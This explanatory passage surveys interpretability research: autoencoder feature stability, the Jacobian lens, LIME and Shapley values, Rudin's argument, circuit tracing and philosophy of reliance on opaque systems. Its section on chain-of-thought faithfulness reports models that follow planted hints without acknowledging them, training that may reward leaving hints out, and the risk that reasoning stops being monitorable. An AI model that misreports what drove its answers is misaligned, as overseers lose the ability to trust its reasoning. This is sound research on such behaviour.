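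(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Like the edges, the tilted directions are perpendicular to one another. No tilted direction has a similarity of more than 0.67 to any edge, so none would count as a match at 0.7. Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space, or *subspace* of the full activation space, and an autoencoder can rebuild any point in it from either set if latents can be negative. The runs therefore differ only in the directions they use to divide this subspace.

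To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in almost every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The region covered by the latents for the 20 was still similar from run to run. They found the same pattern in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted well for the unstable latents in the others.

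That region of GPT-2 is large, however. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively use 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, and the stable ones use about 80%. Regions of that size would overlap to some extent anyway. Knowing the region also doesn't identify the categories, just as knowing that 20 features lie in a plane doesn't identify those features. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

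With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the latents had almost no unstable ones, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately at a similar number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained more stable lists with little loss of accuracy by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often and training briefly again.

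A control experiment used a copy of GPT-2 that still had its random starting weights and had learned nothing. Few latents recurred between autoencoders trained on this copy, yet the descriptions of those latents could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a category, and recurrence is better evidence.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

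Autoencoders find directions that people must then name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started with the names instead, using the tokens in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models. For each token, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

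The method starts from an activation *h* in a middle layer. A small change to *h* alters the final layer at the same position in the text and at every later one. To a first approximation these effects are proportional to the change, and a table of slopes, called a Jacobian, records them. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such tables over 1,000 prompts to get a single table J for each layer. The model already has a matrix W that converts its final layer into a score for every token, so they could calculate

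lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where "norm" rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list of words for the activation. Averaging over many prompts matters because a table from one prompt would mix up the concept with the use that the model makes of it there.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list of words in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". Swapping these two amounts, and nothing else, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

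A category should be useful for more than one question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" while it processed prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model gave the right answers for China each time. They repeated the swap with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly active, so the model may have represented the concept in some other way.

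The named directions make up only a small part of what a model represents. To get a fuller representation of a concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about…" and subtracted the average over other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the variation in this representation lay along a few directions from the lens. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and meanwhile swapped parts of the item's representation for those of another item. Swapping the part along the lens directions brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%.

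Another experiment distinguished the concepts a model can report from the criteria it uses without being asked. While Claude processed a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar for eight passages. The concept "Spanish" therefore affects the model's answers about the language, but something else keeps its prose in Spanish.

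Gurnee and colleagues compare the named concepts to the contents of a "global workspace", an idea from a neuroscience theory about the thoughts that people can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts such thoughts with the brain's unnoticed control of posture and breathing. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

The lens fixes the possible categories in advance and involves no training from random weights, so it avoids the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. But a concept then has to match a single token, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up only as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. The list is also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, there are many ways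 to write one activation as a mixture of named directions. Gurnee and colleagues reduce the possibilities by allowing only a few directions at a time, typically no more than 25, and they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

### Comparison with human categories

A direction labelled with an English word does not necessarily group things the way English speakers do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' groupings with people's, using data from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well items such as "robin" fitted categories such as "bird". The combined data contain 1,049 items in 34 categories.

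Shani and colleagues took each item's embedding from a range of language models and used k-means to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the agreement between these groups and the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. All the models scored above chance, but larger models did not always score higher. BERT, a small, older model, did as well as or better than much larger ones.

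The agreement was weaker within the categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's embeddings reflected this, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, but these distances correlated only weakly with people's ratings. Shani and colleagues also scored the groupings on how well they combined simplicity with low variation inside each group, and the models' groups scored better than the human categories. They conclude that language models are biased towards compression, while people keep distinctions that are useful in context.

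Part of that advantage may come from the method. K-means looks for groups with little internal variation, whereas people did not form categories such as "bird" to minimise distances between embeddings. The comparison also used the embeddings words have when they enter a model, before context affects them. At that stage, a word such as "bat" has the same embedding whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models store words than of the categories they use while processing a sentence.

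### What the instability implies

Autoencoders might produce different lists because the model has no fixed categories, because its categories allow several correct descriptions, or because the method fails to find them. The evidence is against the first explanation. About half of the latents for GPT-2 recur in almost every run, compared with far fewer for a model that has learned nothing. Exchanging "France" for "China" also changes several answers in the expected way.

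The instability is also weak evidence that categories are missing, because an inadequate method can produce unstable lists even when there is one right answer. The artificial data of Nelson and colleagues had exactly 4,096 correct directions, yet standard autoencoders activated very different latents from one run to the next. The test was hard because the data included negative amounts, which a standard autoencoder cannot represent.

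Nelson and colleagues also argue that if two autoencoders find different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is true if both lists of mechanisms are meant to contain the model's smallest parts, but lists at different levels of detail can both be accurate. For example, the same activation can be described as "blue" and "square" or as "blue square". A researcher could test whether the model treats "blue square" as a category of its own by changing that direction and checking whether this affects the model's answers in a way that changing "blue" and "square" separately does not.

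Some concepts may have no natural divisions. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2's latents, active on the names of weekdays, formed a circle. An autoencoder has to cover such a circle with separate directions, and it can place them at many different points, much as languages divide the colour spectrum differently. A better autoencoder might divide the circle the same way every time, but only because its designers had built in a rule for choosing one division.

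This suggests that the method is inadequate for some concepts and that other concepts have several valid descriptions. Nobody has measured how much of the instability comes from each.

Different analyses can divide the same model's activations into different features. This is a bigger problem for claims that a category is absent than for claims that one is present. To show that a model represents France, a researcher needs only one direction that changes the model's answers as predicted, even if another analysis would divide up the activations differently. But some researchers have hoped to verify, for example, that a model will never lie by listing all its features, and that requires a complete list. If one autoencoder has no latent for deception, an autoencoder from another training run might still have one. Only one of Paulo and Belrose's two autoencoders had a latent for countries in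 Supreme Court citations.

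## Do explanations of a model's behaviour give its actual reasons?

A tenant whose landlord's message went to the spam folder wants to know why that one message was filtered, and even a complete list of the model's features would not tell her. Suppose her email provider tells her, "This message asks for money". She would probably accept that explanation, because the message mentioned the rent. But if the filter works like Burrell's, it only adds up weights for single words, and none of them represents a request for money.

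An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person who reads it. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. An explanation of one of its decisions listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation still seems to have been faithful, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were posts about atheism.

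### LIME

That explanation came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues designed to work with any classifier. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain the classification of a text, it goes through four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the text and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
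4. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few words. Errors on copies with large weights count most.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is each copy in turn, π(*z*) is the copy's weight, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty rules out any explanation with more than a fixed number of words.

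Suppose a filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. Keeping or removing each word gives four versions of a message that contains both. LIME might give a weight of 1 to the version with both words, 0.5 to each version with one, and 0.1 to the version with neither. The weighted sum that best fits the filter's scores is then −0.67, plus 0.8 if "free" is present and 0.8 if "prize" is present.

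| Version of the message | Weight | Filter's score | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Only "free" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Only "prize" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Neither word | 0.1 | 0 | −0.67 |

The estimates are good for the message itself and for the copies with one word missing. But adding "free" to a message without "prize" changes nothing, even though someone who reads that "free" adds 0.8 will expect the word to make any message look more like spam. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for explanations that are faithful near the item being explained, and they warn that features that matter there may not matter elsewhere.

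LIME also cannot find the effect of a word that the message lacks. If the filter let through every message with the word "invoice", copies of a message without that word would not reveal this, because LIME only deletes words. For images it hides patches of pixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that this could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They consider the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

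### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it together. With a model, the features are the players and the model's score is the payout. A program starts with no features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

Two features have only two orders. If "free" comes first, it adds 0 to the filter's score, and "prize" then adds 1. If "prize" comes first, it adds 0 and "free" adds 1. The value for "free" is therefore

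½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

and "prize" also gets 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

LIME gave each word 0.8 for the same message, but neither method is wrong. LIME mainly estimates how far the score would fall if someone deleted the word, while the Shapley value is the word's share of the whole score. These shares don't reveal the filter's rule. A filter that added 0.5 for each word separately would have the same Shapley values for this message, but it would give a message containing only "free" a score of 0.5, while the original filter would give it 0.

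Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so programs usually estimate the averages. Leaving a feature out can also be difficult. A program can delete a word from a text, but it has to replace a patient's age with another age because the model requires one. The result depends on which age it uses, just as the importance of a customer's complaints depended on the imaginary customer the shop compared her with.

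### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features behind a single prediction in different orders. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, compared six methods, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. On images, the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was 0.90. These two methods agreed less on tables and text.

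The correlation on images between two other methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was only 0.001. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches rather than single pixels. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes another difference, which is that LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model to inputs and outputs, while gradient methods calculate how steeply the output changes with each feature. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the input image, and SmoothGrad averages them over copies of that image with added noise.

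Such methods calculate different quantities, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that it would be strange if they agreed. On its account, disagreement is informative only between methods that use the same reference point and alter the input in the same way. Different results therefore don't necessarily mean that the methods contradict one another. But this doesn't help the tenant, who sees a single bar chart and can't tell which quantity it shows.

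Even if the methods agreed, that would not prove them right. LIME and Shapley values would both miss the effect of "invoice" if they only deleted words. People can also build a model so that explanation tools give a misleading account of it.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If an explanation matched a model on every possible input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some inputs, and people may not know which. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. She concludes that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start.

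Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about which features the model uses. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may use age and criminal history without using race. Both are correlated with race, so race could stand in for whatever a linear model missed. ProPublica's model therefore did not reveal how COMPAS works. COMPAS may still be unfair, since a score based on arrests can reproduce a bias in policing.

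Her alternative is most convincing for tables whose columns already have a meaning. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Typing errors are also less likely with the shorter model because it needs fewer entries. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

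In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin and her colleagues tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results and correcting the data helped much more than changing the algorithm. In her own experience, mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

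For images, Rudin's criticism of explanations is stronger than her alternative. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look almost the same because they show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. But a list of three rules about single pixels would be no easier to understand than a hidden unit in Burrell's digit network. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

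One form she mentions is reasoning from similar cases. A model could justify a diagnosis by showing the doctor earlier scans that resemble the new one. But if the similarity comes from learned embeddings, the scans may match because of the lettering in the corner, as in the COVID-19 test. For text, a short list of words might be enough for a spam filter, but no short list of rules can translate a contract or hold a conversation.

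Rudin also assumes that an explanation has to be right everywhere, but some purposes require less. LIME's explanation of how one post was classified showed that the classifier of posts on religion relied on message headers. That flaw was reason enough to reject the classifier, so there was no need to describe the whole of it. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without expertise in machine learning used such explanations to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one.

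Partial explanations are less useful for showing that a model has no faults. Even if LIME had listed only religious words for that post, the classifier might still have relied on headers for the next one. A defendant challenging a decision needs the reasons that applied to him, and an approximate explanation may leave them out. Rudin also objects to using explanations to find faults, because people then have to check two models instead of one.

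### Tracing a single answer

A language model usually gives a fluent reply when asked for its reasons. To check that reply, researchers need other evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Lindsey and colleagues used a *replacement model*, described in their companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It imitates part of the original model's calculations with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, much like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For a single prompt, they draw a graph showing which features activated which others on the way to the answer, then remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings. The imitation is imperfect, so the graph also contains error terms that nobody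 can interpret. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two routes to the answer. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and nobody could tell from the answer that the model had used a different one. The reply is partly right, because both methods add the 6 and the 9. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned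 to add by a different process.

An experiment supports their account of the last digits. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the volume's year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

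Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The addition example therefore shows that a model's account of its own steps can be wrong, but not how often it is.

### Does written reasoning mention the hints?

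Many newer models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer, so they might be more faithful than an explanation the model gives afterwards. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. They add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

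Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. They counted only cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning described the hint's effect on the answer rather than just repeating the hint. The table compares three reasoning models, trained to solve problems through a chain of thought, with the best of the ordinary models.

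| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square next to one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A false record of the model's earlier answer | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user merely replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model described the effect of the question. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a few of the changed answers probably had other causes. Models changed their answers in about 1% to 5% of cases even without a hint, compared with roughly 10% to 30% with one.

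Chua and Evans suspect that training made the ordinary models less faithful. Developers often train such models with a reward for the whole response, and a confident argument for D may score higher than an admission that the model followed the professor's hint. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses, it gave higher ratings to the ones that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' reward models.

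A later study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), also found that the rates vary widely. The 12 models it tested, all with publicly available weights, acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The rates also depend on how responses are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The source of a hint also affects how often a model's reasoning records its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool that returned emails or notes. When the information came from the tool, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source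 of all relevant information did not reliably help.

In the latest study, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested hints that are harder to use. They repeated an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a data field beside the question. A complex hint gave a calculation instead, such as (X + D) mod 4, with X as 23 and D as 3. Dividing their sum by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C because A is 0, B is 1 and so on.

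With simple hints, every model chose the suggested answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. It was 17 points for one Qwen model, but that model got a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

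The proposed explanation is that a model can copy an answer without writing anything down but needs written steps for a long calculation. The experiment does not rule out that models were less inclined to follow a hint once they had worked it out in writing. Which calculations need written steps also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed them to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4. That task is easier than it looks because only the last two digits of each number matter.

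Most models also tended to mention complex hints that they could have worked out silently. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training has encouraged this habit and warn that it could disappear if developers train models to satisfy a monitor that reads their reasoning.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no one has planted an artificial hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model may answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X. If it gives a reasonable-sounding argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably didn't determine its answer.

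### What an intervention shows

A plausible story only has to fit an answer that the model has already given. An intervention tests a prediction that could fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. If it takes the two steps, replacing Texas with California inside the model should change the answer to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues made this change, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link alone would not have led to that answer. (The graph does contain a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well, so the two steps are not the whole explanation.)

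The experiments with hints are interventions too. If adding the professor's opinion regularly changes a model's answers to D, the opinion has an effect, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. People can test other explanations in the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model whose stated reason for choosing the television series *Phineas and Ferb* was the show's popularity. If that was the reason, changing a detail of the prompt unrelated to popularity should not change the choice. Interpretability tools, which look inside a model, do not yet make such experiments unnecessary. They brought no improvement in the same paper's tests on Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

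*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that most tests of written reasoning judge a response as a whole and don't show what each step contributed. It cites evidence that a model can keep writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. A step that looks decisive to a reader may therefore have had no influence. The way to find out is to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

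Interventions can mislead as well. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Their method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

A change that has no effect is even harder to interpret. Someone who removed one word at a time from the message with five equally weighted words would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they were the entire reason for the verdict.

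## Can people rely on a system whose criteria nobody can state?

People may be able to find out how often a model's answers are right even if nobody can say why it gave them. Patients rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, because other people have tested them. Philosophers disagree about whether good test results are also enough reason to rely on a system that sorts suspects, scans or borrowers.

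### Computational reliabilism

Durán thinks that people can be justified in believing a system's results without seeing how it works. He developed this view, called *computational reliabilism*, for computer simulations, partly with Nico Formanek, and his 2026 chapter extends it to machine learning. The view adapts a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. For Durán, a system is reliable if it tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. It must also be likely to succeed in cases that have not yet come up, so a good past record is not enough.

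Nobody can observe such a tendency directly, so people have to infer it from *reliability indicators*. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) lists four from Durán and Formanek's earlier work: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the successes and failures of earlier implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán's chapter sorts a longer list into three kinds and applies them to a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces.

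| Kind of indicator | What it includes | The face classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Tests on new data, error rates, handling of data, record of similar methods | Strong on its own photographs |
| Scientific practice | Experts' knowledge, and established concepts and theories built into the system | No use of research on crime |
| Social scrutiny | Replication, debate, agreement with accepted results | No support from established theories of crime |

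Wu and Zhang used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The others showed people whom courts had convicted or the police were looking for. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. This means that if someone picks one photograph from each set at random, the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the right one about 95% of the time. (Durán treats the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different measure.)

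As a control, Wu and Zhang labelled the photographs at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as tossing a coin, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But the control doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with a tendency to commit crimes. The network might have detected something that makes the police or courts more likely to act against a person.

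Durán concludes that the network is unreliable despite its score, because its two categories have no connection to psychology, law or social research on crime. He also argues that looking inside would not help, since it is circular to justify an output by the same functions that computed it. The second argument goes too far, because someone who found that the network was responding to collars would have a good reason to reject it, just as the lettering on the chest X-rays was a reason to reject the COVID-19 classifier. Durán concedes that a post-hoc explanation could show that the network ignored everything relevant to crime.

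His own indicators also require some knowledge of the system. BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. He considers it more reliable than a version that only analysed data would be, because its designers built in accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. To apply that indicator, a person has to know what the designers built in, but doesn't have to trace how the system reached a particular result.

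The phrase "most of the time" in Durán's definition raises a further difficulty. Suppose a face classifier were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people. Its outputs would be true 95% of the time, but 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent. An indicator of reliability is therefore useful only if it concerns the kind of output someone intends to act on.

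Durán accepts that indicators can conflict and that he has no general rule for weighing them. Indicators can also hold in one place and not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

### What reliability leaves out

Creel argues that scientists should keep looking for transparency even when a system is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Humphreys suggested improving such systems by trial and error while treating the link between input and output as a black box. Creel agrees that a record of success matters but gives two reasons why it is not enough.

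Scientists want to explain things as well as predict them. According to several leading accounts of explanation, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they affect one another, which a list of inputs and outputs cannot show. Creel gives the example of a model by the economist Ray Fair, which predicts that the governing party will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists don't consider it a satisfying theory until they know what produces it.

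Her other reason is that transparency helps people find *artefacts*, results caused by a fault in the system rather than by the thing under study. Often people can check a computed result only by running another computation, so access to the process is valuable. Creel does not ask for complete access, because one form of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Her main case is deep neural networks, but she starts with a much simpler model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up in separate areas, even though a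 coin would stay put with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind.

People can run Schelling's model of segregation in any programming language without knowing how the program carries out each step, and they would learn nothing more about segregation by knowing those steps. But the model shows only how segregation could arise. To show that it does arise this way, researchers need evidence that preferences about neighbors cause real people to move. They had none when Schelling introduced the model, and studies in the early 1990s supplied only limited evidence. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and she argues that it limits what people can learn from a model, even a deep neural network, more than opacity does.

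Schelling's model is a convenient starting point for Sullivan because its users know the rule and lack only the details. Users of a neural network often lack the rule itself. In later work, Sullivan says that the inner details matter less than the higher-level features on which a model relies. This claim is weaker, because those features may be what nobody can state about a network. She also qualifies her view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that people should demand stronger validation and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm.

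In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Jensen doubts that the link is the main problem. Unlike Schelling's coins, a machine-learning model already has a basis in data about the world, but on her account it lacks an explanation of the causes behind the patterns it has found. Similarly, sailors who used barometers had ample evidence that a falling reading precedes a storm, but that evidence did not tell them how storms form.

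### A test on black holes

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines a field where nobody can check a result by going to look. The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one telescope the size of the Earth. Because there are large gaps between the telescopes, many different images fit the same data. Algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that the image is smooth.

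The team has published images of two black holes, M87\* in another galaxy and Sagittarius A\* at the centre of our own. It established trust in the images by comparing several imaging methods and many settings for each. Nearly all the evidence favoured a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring changed with the method, so the team treated them as artefacts. For Sagittarius A\*, it sorted many candidate images into four clusters by shape, three with a ring and one without.

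These images did not depend on machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder ask whether the team could use it to analyse data faster, since results lag years behind observations. (An image published in 2024 used data from 2018.) They propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
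3. Researchers first test it where they already have results from other methods.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough to observe the same black holes again at the same resolution, but using the method on something new also requires the fourth. A case from cosmology shows what can go wrong with the training data. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of about 10%. But it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and its opacity made it hard for researchers to find out why.

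Doboszewski and Elder describe a successful search for asteroids in images from the Hubble telescope. Volunteers, 11,482 in all, marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a classifier trained on their work flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists examined these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The classifier's opacity did no harm here because people checked what it found, though they could not tell from those checks how many trails it had missed.

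The fourth condition depends on the methods being independent. If two methods are each wrong about some feature one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If one method takes its assumptions from the other, both may be wrong almost one time in ten. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a sharper image of M87\*, has this problem. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, and its designers set the simulated mass partly from the team's earlier result. PRIMO doesn't use a neural network and is less opaque than methods that do, yet Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail in its image.

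The opacity that worries them most is in simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A\*, which also involve no machine learning. The team compared these simulations with 11 observed properties, and no simulation matched them all. Two of the standard versions matched nine properties, failing only on how the source varies over time. Six experimental versions passed every test at first, but each failed at least one after longer runs. Researchers know the equations, but they cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong, or the calculations are too coarse, so they don't know which assumption to change.

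The case supports Durán on the images, because comparing methods can establish that there is a ring without explaining how each method works. It also weakens Creel's point about artefacts, since the team identified the unreliable bright spots by the same comparison. Creel's argument fits the simulations well, however. Comparing them with the observations showed that something was wrong, and finding out what requires knowing how the parts of the simulation produce its results. Sullivan is right that the problem lies in how the model relates to the black hole. But more evidence alone may not resolve it, because the team already has 11 measurements and cannot trace the mismatch to a cause.

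### Reliability without labels

All these arguments are strongest when the results can be compared with something. Clustering has no correct labels, so a program that divides patients into new groups has no error rate. Researchers can't easily test the program on known cases either, because one that recovers known diseases may still find a new group that isn't a disease.

Agreement between clustering methods is also harder to interpret. Two programs may agree because they use the same columns. They may disagree because each looks for a different kind of group, in which case, as Hennig argued, both answers may be correct. The telescope team, by contrast, could treat differences between its images as faults because all its methods were meant to show the same black hole.

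Instead of measuring an error rate, a researcher can test stability by drawing new samples of patients and checking whether the same groups come back. Groups can be stable even when no gap separates them. If blood pressure in a population is spread evenly from 100 to 200, k-means with two groups will cut the range near 150 in every large sample, because the method always halves an even spread.

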